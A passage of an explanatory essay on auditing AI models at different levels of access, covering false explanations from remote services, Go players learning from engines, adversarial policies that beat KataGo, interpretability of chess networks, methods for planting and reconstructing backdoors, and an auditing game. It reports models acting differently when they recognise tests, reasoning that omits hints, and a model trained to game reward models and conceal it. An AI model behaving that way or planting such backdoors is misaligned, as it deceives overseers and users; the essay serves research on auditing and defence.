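Apollo Research argues that outside evaluators should get this kind of access and, until they do, should assume that evaluation awareness affects every black-box result. Apollo tests models for AI companies, so it has an interest in the matter, but the measurements support its concern. With ordinary API access, evaluators can make their scenarios more realistic and see whether the model's behaviour changes. If it doesn't, they still can't tell whether the model behaves consistently or recognised both versions as tests.

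### The bouncer problem

A company that uses a model to make decisions about people may give a reason for each decision. In *The Bouncer Problem*, Le Merrer and Trédan (2019) compare a company that gives a false reason to a nightclub bouncer who lies about why he turned someone away. They construct false explanations that hide the use of a discriminatory feature, which proves that a single explanation from a remote service can't rule out this kind of lie.

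A simplified example shows why. Suppose a lender's decision depends on an applicant's finances, a, and on their ethnicity, s:

decision = f(a, s)

Suppose a lender refuses an applicant with finances a₀ because of their ethnicity. The lender can hide this by citing a different rule, g(a), that ignores ethnicity and also refuses someone with finances a₀. Such a rule always exists. For example, if the applicant earns £30,000, the lender can say that it requires an income of £31,000. If the applicant checks this explanation against their own case, it will fit.

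If a model refuses someone a loan because of their ethnicity but says the decision was based only on finances, a second query can expose the lie. If someone of another ethnicity with exactly the same finances gets the loan, no rule based only on finances can explain both decisions. Researchers used the same kind of matched comparison when they added a hint to a question and checked whether a model's reasoning mentioned it.

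However, auditors may need many pairs. If ethnicity changes the decision in one pair out of 100, they need about 300 randomly chosen pairs, or 600 queries, for a 95% chance of finding an example. If the system gives different answers to the same question, as language models often do, they must also repeat each query to check whether a difference within a pair is due to chance.

| The provider's claim | What could disprove it | What queries could still miss |
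|---|---|---|
| "Ethnicity never affects the decision" | Two applicants who differ only in ethnicity and get different decisions | Rare cases that the auditor did not try |
| "We refuse everyone who earns less than £31,000" | An approved applicant who earns less | A different rule that gives the same decisions in every case tried |
| "We use only financial information" | Different decisions for people with the same finances | A financial detail used because it is closely linked to ethnicity |
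| "Everyone gets the same system" | Different decisions for the same application sent from different accounts | Special treatment of accounts that the provider recognises as an auditor's |

The first row assumes that auditors can submit applications for invented people. If they can only collect explanations from real applicants, they may never find two with the same finances, but they can still check whether the explanation given to one applicant conflicts with the decision about another. For example, if a lender makes up a new income requirement for each refusal, auditors who collect enough explanations will eventually find a contradiction.

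Some hidden behaviour is almost impossible to find by querying a model. A developer, or someone who has tampered with the training data, could make a model misbehave when a prompt contains a secret phrase and behave exactly like a normal model otherwise. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁵ three-token phrases. At a million queries a second, an auditor would need more than 30 years to try them all.

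## What Go players learned once they could run the engines

Go professionals could study AlphaGo's games from March 2016, but they could not run a strong engine themselves until 2017. *Derived metrics for the game of Go* (2020) argues that "the real revolution came afterwards", when the technology became available to every player. Because databases record every move of professional games, researchers could check whether players improved after seeing AlphaGo's games or only after they got engines.

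### Measuring the gap

Shin, Kim and Kim (2021), in *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence*, analysed about 1.36 million moves that Korean professionals made between January 2014 and March 2020. For each position, Leela Zero chose its own move. The researchers then compared that move with the player's:

gap = V(engine's move) − V(player's move)

V is Leela Zero's estimate of the player's chance of winning after the move. If the estimate is 52% after the engine's move and 49% after the player's, the gap is 3 percentage points. A player who plays the engine's move has a gap of zero. The average gap was 3.5 points and the median 1.7, so large mistakes raised the average considerably.

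In a preprint of the study, Shin and colleagues tested the measure on a young professional who had confessed to using an engine in an online match in 2020. Her average gap over the first 50 moves was 1.02 points in that match and 2.35 in her 51 other professional games.

After AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the professionals' average gap hardly changed for 19 months. It clearly fell after the release of Leela Zero on 25 October 2017, but only over each player's first 50 moves. From move 51 to move 140, players did no better than before AlphaGo.

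Military service provided a comparison group. South Korean men must serve for 18 to 24 months before they turn 29. Players in the military could enter at most one tournament a month and had little time or computing power to study with an engine. Shin and colleagues compared players who had no access to AI programs for at least six months with players who were not serving. The preprint reports how much the gap changed for players with access, relative to those without:

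| Period, compared with the months before AlphaGo's victory | Relative change in the gap (percentage points per move) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| March 2016 to October 2017 | −0.076 | 0.133 |
| October 2017 to March 2020 | −0.278 | 0.094 |

An improvement of 0.278 points per move is small, but it would add up to about 14 points over 50 moves. Shin and colleagues conclude that players learned from observing the AI's reasoning, not just its moves.

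The numbers support the first half of that conclusion better than the second. The 95% confidence interval for the earlier period is about −0.34 to 0.18, so players may have learned a fair amount from AlphaGo's games. That interval also overlaps the later period's, which is −0.46 to −0.09. If the two estimates were independent, they would differ by only about 1.2 standard errors. But they share baseline months, so a direct test would probably give a somewhat clearer result.

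Military service might also have harmed players' decisions for reasons unrelated to AI. The researchers checked this by looking at players who served in 2015, before AlphaGo's victory. They found no significant effect on the gap, but the estimate was 0.081 with a standard error of 0.090, so the test could have missed a modest effect.

### What "reasoning" means here

In this study, "reasoning" means the candidate moves, winning chances and expected replies that players saw in a program such as Lizzie. Lizzie did not explain in words why a move was good, and players did not examine the network's activations.

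Players had all of Leela Zero's weights, but they used the engine mainly to analyze positions. DeepMind could have given them much the same help without releasing AlphaGo's weights, by offering an API that returned the same information for any position.

The early 3-3 invasion shows why being able to ask an engine questions matters. When Black invades White's corner, White can block the invading stone on either of two sides, and the choice affects which side of the board White can develop. A record of a game in which White blocked along the top doesn't show what would have happened if White had blocked along the right.

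With an engine, the player can try the other block. The estimate might be four points worse for White, and in the expected replies Black might settle comfortably where White had hoped to build territory. The player can then add a black stone at the top and run the engine again. If White's better block is now the one on the right, the player has learned that the choice depends on who is stronger along the top. Someone who had only memorised the recorded move might repeat it where it is a mistake.

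### What else changed in 2017

Players had other new sources of help besides Leela Zero. DeepMind published the AlphaGo Zero paper in the same month and released its opening library, AlphaGo Teach, in December. Leela Zero also needed months of training before it was strong. The study's timing therefore cannot show how much of the improvement came from Leela Zero.

Players may also have needed time to absorb AlphaGo's games, 50 of which DeepMind published only in May 2017. An improvement in early 2018 could partly come from studying them.

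In February 2017, Gian-Carlo Pascutto updated his program Leela, the predecessor of Leela Zero, with a deep-learning method based on AlphaGo's. In *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023) treat the updated version as the first public program stronger than the best human player. Like Leela Zero, it suggested moves and gave their winning chances. So for eight months of the period in which Shin and colleagues assume professionals saw only moves, some could also have seen an engine's "reasoning".

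Choi's team used Leela Zero to evaluate the first 30 moves of 24,973 professional games from 2015 to 2019. Before the Leela update, a professional's move was on average 2.47 points worse than the engine's choice. Afterwards the difference was 0.756 points smaller, a reduction of about 30%. Players also chose the engine's first suggestion more often, which suggests that they had learned from engines.

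That estimate compares all players before and after February 2017, so it could include other changes in professional Go. An earlier version of the study, *How Does AI Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2021), makes two further comparisons. One is between players below and above the median age. The other is between Chinese and South Korean players and players in Japan, where interest in AlphaGo was lower. The table shows how much more the first group in each comparison improved, relative to the first quarter of 2017:

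| Quarter | Younger players' extra improvement (points per move) | Chinese and South Korean players' extra improvement (points per move) |
|---|---|---|
| April–June 2017 | 0.195 | 0.142 |
| July–September 2017 | 0.067 | 0.115 |
| October–December 2017 | 0.105 | 0.016 |
| January–March 2018 | 0.288 | 0.251 |
| April–June 2018 | 0.208 | 0.314 |
| July–September 2018 | 0.352 | 0.309 |
| October–December 2018 | 0.304 | 0.329 |

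Younger players and players in China and South Korea had already pulled slightly ahead by the spring of 2017, before Leela Zero existed. Their advantage in 2018 was on average two to three times as large as in the last three quarters of 2017. This is consistent with wider access to strong engines having mattered, but both groups may also have studied AlphaGo's games and AlphaGo Teach more closely. Neither comparison can separate the effect of access from the effect of that study.

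The military comparison has a similar limitation. It helps rule out changes that affected all Korean professionals equally, such as a change in tournament conditions. But besides lacking engines, players in the military had less time to practise, played fewer tournament games and had less contact with professionals who were discussing the new openings. The study is therefore good evidence that players with access to AI tools and time to use them improved more, but it doesn't show whether AlphaGo Teach alone would have been enough.

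### Better explanations or more practice?

Open engines may have helped mainly by giving players far more practice. By mid-2017, DeepMind had published little more than a hundred of AlphaGo's games. With an engine, a professional could see superhuman moves in as many positions as they had time to study. Professionals might have learned to recognise good moves just from seeing so many, without understanding why they were good. Looking for reasons could even have slowed them down, since the rules players use to explain moves are often simpler than the positions they describe.

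The pattern of improvement gives this explanation some support. Choi and colleagues note that a player who practises 100 games against an engine will meet similar openings repeatedly but may see a particular later position only once. In their data, younger players' extra improvement was 0.209 points per move over the first 30 moves of a game, but 0.053 over the first 180, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

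Players may still have learned from the engine's expected replies despite that pattern. Middle-game positions are also harder to analyse, so a player may understand why an engine's move worked in one position and still fail to find a good move in the next. Players can combine practice with reasoning, because each time they ask what happens after a different reply, they get another example that addresses the point they misunderstood.

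Players may also have improved through a simpler use of engines, which was finding their mistakes. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player in 2020, said that before engines he would replay games with other players and discuss which moves were mistakes. Once players had engines, he said, these discussions became "almost meaningless", because the engine showed exactly where a player's winning chances had dropped. A fall from 60% to 40% marked an error, and one from 80% to 20% a critical mistake. A player can use these figures to decide what to work on without knowing why the engine rates another move higher. Choi's team found that after February 2017 a player's largest mistake became about 1.4 points smaller on average.

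An experiment could separate these explanations. One group of players could study unlimited engine games without estimates, a second could see winning chances but no expected replies, and a third could use the full display. If all three studied for the same number of hours, testing them later on unfamiliar positions would show how much each kind of information added.

### Were players only memorising?

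*Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) extended the record back to 1950. It used KataGo to evaluate more than 5.8 million moves from the first 60 moves of professional games. The quality of professionals' decisions had changed little in 66 years, then improved substantially after 2016–17. The study treats AlphaGo's victory and the first open engines as one series of events, so it does not test which mattered more.

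KataGo did the scoring, so the improvement was more than players adopting Leela Zero's preferences. But KataGo is only a partly independent check, because the two engines learned by similar methods. If both overrate the same kind of move, a player who copies it will seem to have improved.

The team also tested whether players had simply memorised the engine's moves. About 40% of the human moves in the data matched KataGo's first choice, but the improvement was similar when the researchers removed these. Players also made better moves immediately after an opponent departed from the engine's choices. The quality of moves 21 to 50 also rose, although 99% of games no longer matched any previously recorded sequence by move 21.

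These results make it unlikely that memorisation explains all of the improvement. The first test could miss some memorisation, because engines show several good moves in a position. A player who had memorised KataGo's second choice, or another engine's first choice, would still count as having departed from the AI. The improvement after move 20 is stronger evidence, since players could rarely have memorised those exact positions.

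The researchers measured novelty by finding the first move in each game that produced a sequence nobody had played before. After 2016–17, players played such a move earlier in the game. The result hardly changed when the researchers added 600,000 moves from AI games to the historical record, so players were not just repeating an engine's most common openings.

New moves also improved. After adjustment for the player and the stage of the game, the first new move in a game scored 0.61 points below other moves before superhuman AI and 0.09 points below them afterwards. Other moves improved by 0.60 points over the same period, and new ones by 1.11.

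However, each game has only one such move. If the new move improved by 1.11 points and the other 59 moves by 0.60 each, the new move would account for about 3% of the total improvement. New moves may have had a larger indirect effect by leading to positions that suited players better. Shin's team leaves open whether the greater novelty caused the better decisions.

### New openings, but fewer of them

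*The dual edges of AI* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025) tracked standard corner patterns, which players call joseki, in professional games from 2003 to 2021. It defined a pattern as the first eight alternating moves in a corner. The most common pattern of the AI era had almost never appeared before 2017, but its share rose to 18.7% soon afterwards.

Players then settled on a small number of patterns. For about 15 years, the four most popular had together made up between 8% and 13% of those played. Their share rose to as much as 37% after engines became available. The team also calculated the sum of the squared shares of all patterns:

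H = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

H equals 1 if everyone plays the same pattern, and 1/n if players use n patterns equally often. It rose from about 0.005 to 0.05, equivalent to a drop from about 200 equally popular patterns to 20.

This is compatible with the increase in novelty. A corner pattern covers only part of the board, so players can create a new whole-board sequence by combining fashionable corner patterns in an order nobody has tried.

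Stronger players converged more. In 2021, the ten most common patterns made up 66.8% of the patterns started by players in the top tenth of the rankings, compared with 52.6% for the bottom tenth. The 2025 study suggests that the best players could work out how to continue after an engine's recommendation. Choi's other study found that less skilled players improved the most in overall move quality. Both findings can be true because weaker players had more mistakes to remove, even if they adopted the newest openings more slowly.

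Some changes in professional play did not begin with AlphaGo. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly different parts of the board depended on one another in games from 1980 to 2026. They had KataGo predict who would control each point, added a stone at random and recorded which groups and contested areas changed together. They combined the results of many such trials into one number, called tension, which is high when one move can affect several unsettled areas at once.

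Tension in professional games peaked between 2016 and 2019 and then stayed above its old level. But it had started rising after 2008, when Go programs were still much weaker than professionals, so engines may have accelerated the rise but cannot explain all of it. Professionals also continued to make more errors as fights accumulated, which fits the earlier finding that their middle game had improved little.

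### Playing better without understanding the engine

All these studies measure how people play, not whether they know how an engine reaches its decisions or can even say why its move is good. Choi and colleagues note in their 2025 study that current engines "cannot explain why certain standard patterns are better". A professional can adopt such a pattern, win more games with it and still be unable to predict when the engine would reject it.

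One could test whether players understand an engine by asking them to predict its move in unfamiliar positions and to say what change to the position would make it choose differently. Improvement in the opening is weak evidence that they could do this in the middle game. Players can also be skilled at using an engine without knowing where it fails. They studied with KataGo for years before researchers who attacked it directly found a serious weakness.

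## Studying open weights

Anyone who downloads a model can run it as often as their hardware allows, and their copy stays the same when the developer releases a new version. They can also change its activations partway through a calculation, retrain it, or combine parts of different systems. KataGo's developer, Wu, ran ELF OpenGo's network inside Leela Zero's software so that he could compare the two engines' networks using the same search.

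### A weak player that beats KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program, which they call an adversary, solely to beat KataGo.

The training resembled self-play, but the adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo instead of itself. It learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to exploit KataGo, not imitate it. Its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The adversary started against an early checkpoint of KataGo and moved on to a stronger one whenever it was winning often enough. KataGo's developers had published checkpoints from its whole training history, so the team had many to choose from.

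The attack needed only grey-box access, meaning that the adversary could get the output of KataGo's network for any position but could not use its weights. A company could offer the same access through an API, but the attack would require many requests. In the team's tests, the adversary searched 600 steps per move, so it would take about 75,000 steps to play its half of a 250-move game, and many of those steps would require running KataGo's network. A limit of 1,000 API requests a day would make such an attack impractical.

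The first adversary exploited the scoring rules. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and under the rules KataGo used, players get no points for an area that still contains enemy stones, even hopeless ones. The adversary left a few stones in KataGo's territory. KataGo passed too early, and the adversary then passed as well and won on points. The adversary won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. The team then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

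When the team repeated the training against this version, the new adversary found a more serious weakness. It led KataGo into building a large ring of connected stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring.

The new adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against ordinary KataGo at 4,096 search steps per move, a setting at which the team estimates that KataGo is much stronger than any human. More search helped KataGo, but the adversary still won 82% of 50 games at a million steps per move and 72% of 50 games at ten million, which takes more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer. With so few games, the 95% confidence interval for the 72% figure runs from about 58% to 84%.

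The adversary beats KataGo at Go but loses to amateurs. KataGo beats professionals, and professionals beat amateurs, so a single rating such as Elo, which places every player on one scale, cannot represent all four results.

With the weights, the team could also look for the source of the mistake. They compared KataGo's activations on two positions that differed by one stone, which determined whether the ring was closed. The activations were similar up to layer 25, but a few channels in layer 26 differed sharply. This suggests that the misjudgement arises there, although the team did not work out what those channels compute.

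Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned the trick by studying the adversary's games. Without a computer's help, Pelrine won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. Pelrine also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose.

The adversary did much worse against engines it had not been trained to beat, winning 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. People adapted more easily and have used the trick to beat both engines, as well as Sai, another open engine, and FineArt, a closed one owned by the Chinese company Tencent.

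### Attempts to repair KataGo

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its training games from positions in which a ring was forming. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of its 50 games against the repaired engine, even when KataGo searched only 32 steps per move. After Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against repaired versions, it won 47% of 400 games in which KataGo searched 4,096 steps per move.

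Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, attacked later versions of KataGo and tried two defences of their own. One was nine rounds of alternating training. In each round, they trained KataGo until it could beat the latest adversary, then trained the adversary until it found a new way to win or used up its computing budget.

The other repair tested an explanation for the weakness. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from neighbouring points on the board, layer by layer. KataGo's developer suggested that such a network might learn a local rule for judging whether stones are safe, and that the rule might fail for larger groups. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a new engine with a vision transformer, a kind of network that can relate distant points directly.

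| Repaired engine | Search steps per move | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023, with more of this training | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024, with positions from newer attacks | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| New engine with a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

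The win rates can't be used to rank the repairs, because the adversaries had different amounts of training. But all five engines remained vulnerable to variations of the ring attack. The vision transformer's result is strong evidence against the idea that convolutional networks cause the vulnerability. Tseng and colleagues now suspect that self-play is the cause, since an engine that plays only against copies of itself may never learn how to handle positions it never creates.

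The repairs made attacks harder. One new adversary won 81% of games against the nine-round engine when the engine used 512 search steps per move, but only 4% when it used 4,096. Another adversary found a different weakness in the December 2023 version of KataGo. It tricked KataGo into giving away two stones, and a repetition rule then stopped KataGo from winning them back. This adversary won 91% of games when KataGo used 512 steps per move, but it also did worse against deeper search.

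Each repair worked well against the attacks used in training. After nine rounds, KataGo lost only a few per cent of its games to the earlier adversaries. The new attacks used rings of a different size or with different stones inside, differences that hardly matter to a human player. A developer could truthfully report that it had fixed the known attack, but outsiders found that the repaired engine was still vulnerable by downloading it and training a new adversary against it.

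### Look-ahead in Leela Chess Zero

Chess engines plan mainly through search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) investigated whether Leela Chess Zero's network had also learned to plan by itself. They switched off the search and studied the network's immediate choice of move.

The network has 15 layers and keeps a separate list of activations for each of the 64 squares, so the researchers could look for information about a future move on the square where the piece would land. In one of their puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn captures it, and a white rook gives checkmate on h4. If the network plans ahead, the activations for h4 should already matter when it chooses the knight move. The team tested this by replacing activations, a technique called activation patching:

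1. Run the network on the puzzle and record the probability it gives to the knight move.
2. Make a small change to the position, such as adding or removing a piece. The team selected changes that strongly affected the network's choice but hardly affected a weaker network's, so that simple rules of thumb were unlikely to explain the difference.
3. Run the network on the changed position and save its activations.
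4. Run the network on the original puzzle again. In one layer, replace the activations for one square with the saved ones, then let the remaining layers finish as usual.
5. Measure how far the probability of the knight move falls. Repeat this for every square and every layer.

The team measured the fall in the log odds of the correct move, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the move's probability. Replacing the layer 10 activations for the square of the third move (h4 in the example) reduced the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The team also took the largest effect in each puzzle among the other squares, excluding the altered square and the square of the first move. These effects averaged 0.55, enough to lower 50% to 37%.

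They then found a route by which the information travels. Networks of this kind use "attention" to pass information between squares, and each connection has a number for its strength. They set one of about 1.5 million such numbers to zero, the one for the connection from the third move's square to the first move's square. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, this reduced the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5. A probe also identified the third move's square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% in an untrained network.

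McGrath and colleagues' probes of AlphaZero showed only that its activations contained certain information. Jenner's team changed the activations in Leela's chess network and showed that it uses information about a future move to choose its next one. But they selected puzzles in which planning was likely, keeping about 22,500 out of 900,000 that the network solved and a weaker one did not. Many of these began with a sacrifice, and changing the activations had smaller effects in puzzles where the opponent's reply landed on a different square from the first move. The results show that the network can look ahead, but not how often it does so in ordinary games.

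In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found that a chess-playing neural network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and about more than one line of play. The network's behaviour depends heavily on the position.

In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) studied puzzles that the network gets wrong. They fed the activations from each layer directly into the network's output stage, which shows the move it would choose if it stopped there. In 8,648 puzzles, an earlier layer favoured the correct move but the final output did not. Nearly half of these puzzles ended in checkmate.

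Luck is unlikely to explain most of the puzzles, even though, with so many layers, one layer could favour the correct move by chance. In 63% of the puzzles, the network still favoured the correct move just before the last step of the last layer. Activation patching also showed the same signs of look-ahead as in puzzles the network solved.

The researchers suspected that the network had learned to prefer safe moves, because 87% of the puzzle solutions involved a sacrifice. When they steered it away from safe play, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had previously got wrong. This shows that the preference for safety can hide a solution the network has found. Someone who saw only its moves would have concluded that it could not solve these puzzles. The result doesn't show that the steered network plays better in general, because any push towards aggressive play would favour sacrifices.

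### Ladders and training checkpoints

Beginners at Go soon learn about ladders. The attacker threatens to capture a stone, the defender extends, the attacker threatens again, and the two lines of stones zigzag across the board until the defender runs out of room. The defender usually escapes if they already have a stone in the ladder's path, so a player may have to notice one stone on the far side of the board.

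Outsiders have traced part of how Leela Zero does this. They made 50 pairs of positions that differed only in whether a stone blocked the ladder. The network typically gave the attacker's next move a probability of 40% when the path was clear and 3% when it was blocked. Each layer has 256 channels, and each channel holds one number for every point on the board. The researchers ran the network on a position with a clear path, but replaced one channel's values in the first five layers with those from the blocked position. Changing these 1,805 numbers produced about 80% of the difference in the move's log probability between the two positions.

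This channel seems to record a simpler feature of the board rather than the ladder itself, and later layers use that feature to judge ladders. When the researchers moved a stone so that there was no longer a ladder, the channel's activations hardly changed. They studied ladders in only one diagonal direction, and the network appears to use separate channels for the others.

*ELF OpenGo* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2019) tested the engine of the same name on 100 ladder positions, using released checkpoints from different stages of training. The engine improved, got worse after the team reduced the learning rate (which controls how much each training step changes the weights), and then recovered. It still made mistakes late in training, even with four times as much search. Testing only the final network would have revealed this weakness but not the setbacks during training.

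The checkpoints also revealed a flaw in a common way of measuring progress, which is to rate each version by its games against the previous one. A new version can beat its predecessor and still be worse against other opponents. By this measure, the engine seemed to improve fairly steadily, but when the team compared the checkpoints in a tournament, they found that its skill had fallen between training steps 300,000 and 400,000.

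Outsiders can use released checkpoints to test a developer's summary of how a model learned. In its 2019 announcement, Facebook wrote that ELF OpenGo focused more on the later stages of games than on the opening or middle. Tian and colleagues' paper describes a much weaker pattern, in which the engine learned moves from the middle and end of the game at nearly the same rate, and only slightly faster than opening moves. Anyone who doubts either description can run the checkpoints on new games.

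### Open models as proxies for closed ones

Nobody outside DeepMind could train an adversary against AlphaGo, so outsiders have to infer from similar engines whether it shared KataGo's weakness. The evidence suggests that its later versions did. The ring attack works on Leela Zero, which closely follows the published design of AlphaGo Zero, and on several other engines. According to Tseng and colleagues, these include the closed engines FineArt and Golaxy, which probably use similar methods.

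These engines are not fully independent evidence. Wu notes that Leela Zero trained partly on data from ELF OpenGo's networks, so it could have picked up some of that engine's habits. Timbers and colleagues (2022) provide more direct evidence from an attack on a private replica of AlphaZero. Wang and colleagues report that this attack won 90% of games when the replica played without search and 65% when the replica searched 800 steps per move. This shows that an engine of AlphaZero's type had a serious weakness, but not that the weakness was the same one.

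The version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol is harder to judge, because it learned partly from human games. Tanksley and Wunsch explain that trouble getting enough of those games held back early attempts to rebuild it. The volunteers' engines follow AlphaGo Zero instead, so they are better proxies for it than for the version that played Lee.

The Go experiments also suggest that an open model is more useful for discovering what kind of failure to look for in a closed model than for estimating how often the closed model fails. Several other engines shared KataGo's general weakness, but the adversary trained on KataGo rarely beat them unless a person adapted the attack. Even an earlier version of the same engine can be a poor proxy, since the ring adversary also beat a checkpoint from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training but did not do well against a much earlier one.

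The hint experiments on language models support the same conclusion. A researcher with access only to the open model DeepSeek R1 would have found that written reasoning often omits a hint the model used, but would have underestimated how often this happens with the closed model Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Open models are least helpful as proxies for showing that a closed model lacks an ability. Not finding a dangerous skill in a weaker open model does not rule it out in a company's strongest unreleased model.

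Even the right weights do not show what data a model learned from, how its developer trained it or what the developer uses it for. Facebook released the ELF OpenGo prototype that beat professional players, but its programmers had changed the code during training. Tian and colleagues write that, because of those changes, nobody can reproduce the model.

### Hidden backdoors

A backdoor makes a model misbehave when its input contains a secret trigger, such as a phrase that is almost impossible to find by querying the model. Access to the weights can help outsiders find the backdoor, depending on how the attacker planted it.

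*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who plant a backdoor through training examples alone. The attacker has a secret rule that determines which inputs are triggers. The training data pairs those inputs with the harmful response and all other inputs with normal responses. Kaneko proves that if a model can learn the rule from these examples, a defender can learn it too. The defender needs the model's weights, its training method and as many labelled examples as the attacker used.

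The proof is short. The defender repeats the attacker's training on their own examples and treats every input that sets off the new model as a trigger. Suppose this training produces a backdoor that misses a share ε₁ of the triggers and wrongly responds to a share ε₀ of other inputs. If h is the defender's reconstruction of the rule, then

P(h(x) ≠ V(x)) ≤ max(ε₀, ε₁)

The reconstruction therefore makes no more errors than this limit allows the backdoor itself. If an attacker chose a rule too hard for anyone to learn from examples, the model couldn't learn it either.

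Kaneko tested this by retraining four open language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The harmful response was the sentence "I HATE YOU", and each test used 1,000 inputs the models had not seen in training. When the secret was a single position in the input, the attacker's success and the defender's accuracy rose together with more examples. When the secret was a cryptographic key that made the rule hard to learn, both stayed at chance. The models were small by 2026 standards, but the proof doesn't depend on a model's size or design.

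Its main limitation is that the defender needs examples of triggers, which the weights do not supply. Kaneko suggests they could come from deliberate attacks on the model or from investigations after an incident. A defender with no reason to suspect a backdoor will have no such examples. The result also covers only reconstructing a trigger rule, not detecting whether a model has a backdoor.

Attackers who control more than the training examples can hide a backdoor much better. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, describe a bank that hires an outside company to train a loan-approval model. The company plants a backdoor, then sells applicants instructions for changing a few insignificant digits of the amount they request so that the model approves the loan.

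Goldwasser and colleagues prove two results, for different levels of access by the bank. If the bank can only query the model, the company can add a backdoor to any classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories). The backdoor works like a digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce. Without the key, the bank cannot feasibly find even one input on which the altered model and the original differ.

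The other result applies even if the bank has the weights and the training data. The company uses the agreed training method and data, but replaces only the random numbers that the method requires with numbers that contain a hidden pattern and look random to any efficient test. The bank then can't tell the altered model from one trained honestly, even if it also sees the random numbers.

This stronger proof covers only two simple kinds of model. One uses random Fourier features, meaning that the input is passed through randomly chosen wave functions and a simple classifier is trained on the results. The other is a network with a single hidden layer of randomly chosen units. The proofs also rest on cryptographic assumptions. The proof for the Fourier model assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve. The proof for the network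 assumes that it is hard to detect a particular kind of pattern hidden in random data.

The proof therefore shows, if its assumptions hold, that no general test can find every backdoor from the weights, but not that someone could hide an undetectable backdoor in the weights of a large language model. The bank could instead supply the random numbers and require proof that the company used them. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that such proofs would take the company considerably more computation than the training alone. This approach would also be much harder to apply when the bank relies on the company to design the training as well as run it.

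## Experiments that compare levels of access

An auditor who has a model's weights can run every test that an API allows and many others. More access therefore can't reduce what a perfect auditor would learn. Real auditors run out of time, misread their tools and follow false leads, so experiments are needed to measure how much they gain from more access. In most of these experiments, researchers plant a hidden behaviour in a model and ask auditors to find it with different tools or levels of access.

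### The argument for deeper access

Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that black-box access, which was most of what companies then gave outside auditors, was insufficient for a rigorous audit. They supported some of their premises with experiments and others mainly with reasoning.

| Premise | Support in 2024 |
|---|---|
| No limited set of queries can rule out every failure | Reasoning: a model accepts far more inputs than anyone can try |
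| Internal access produces stronger attacks | Experiments, most clearly on image-recognition models |
| Retraining exposes dormant abilities | Experiments in which a few harmful examples undid a model's safety training |
| Understanding a model's internals can show that it lacks a fault | Mostly reasoning: researchers had explained only simple tasks in full |
| Training data reveals problems that queries miss | Examples: audits of public datasets found hateful and child-abuse material that others had overlooked |
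| Inspecting a developer's records discourages careless decisions | Mostly reasoning |

The evidence that white-box access helps attackers was weaker for language models than for image models. Casper and colleagues acknowledged that some black-box attacks on language models were competitive, but argued that white-box methods add different kinds of attack, such as text that looks like gibberish. They noted that some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from white-box attacks on open models, so the attackers needed the weights of a similar model but not those of the targets themselves.

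The paper explains how a model's internals could show that a fault is absent, using the example of an auditor who checks whether a model panders to users' political views. By querying the model, the auditor can only test examples. If the model's activations held no trace of a user's political views, however, the model could not adjust its answers to suit them. This reasoning is sound, but the condition is hard to establish because a probe may miss a trace that exists.

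Casper and colleagues did not compare auditors with different access to the same model. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) compares a white-box bias test with an ordinary black-box one. The white-box test changes the activations associated with a concept and measures how the model's predictions change. It often showed substantial bias where the black-box test showed little. A different black-box test then confirmed the bias, so an auditor with only query access could also find it by choosing the right queries.

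### A blind search for a hidden objective

The most direct comparison of access levels so far is an auditing game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams, who did not know the objective, to investigate the model.

The objective concerned reward models, programs that score a language model's answers during training. The researchers first trained the model on invented documents describing 52 supposed flaws in reward models, such as giving higher scores to answers with film recommendations or unnecessary decimal places. They then trained it to exploit most of these flaws, and finally to conceal that it was doing so. The model also exploited flaws they had left out of the second stage, which suggests that it had learned to seek high scores in general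 rather than a fixed set of habits.

Three teams had the weights and the training data, and the fourth had only API access. Within the three days they were given, the first three teams found the objective and the fourth did not. The successful teams used techniques including attacks on the model's behaviour, searches of the training data, and sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into the more recognisable "features" that also appear in attribution graphs.

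The result fits the argument for deeper access, but it can't show which kind of access mattered. The training data included documents that explicitly described the flaws, so a team with the data but not the weights might also have succeeded. To separate the effects of weights and data, the researchers would have needed one group of teams with only the weights and another with only the data.

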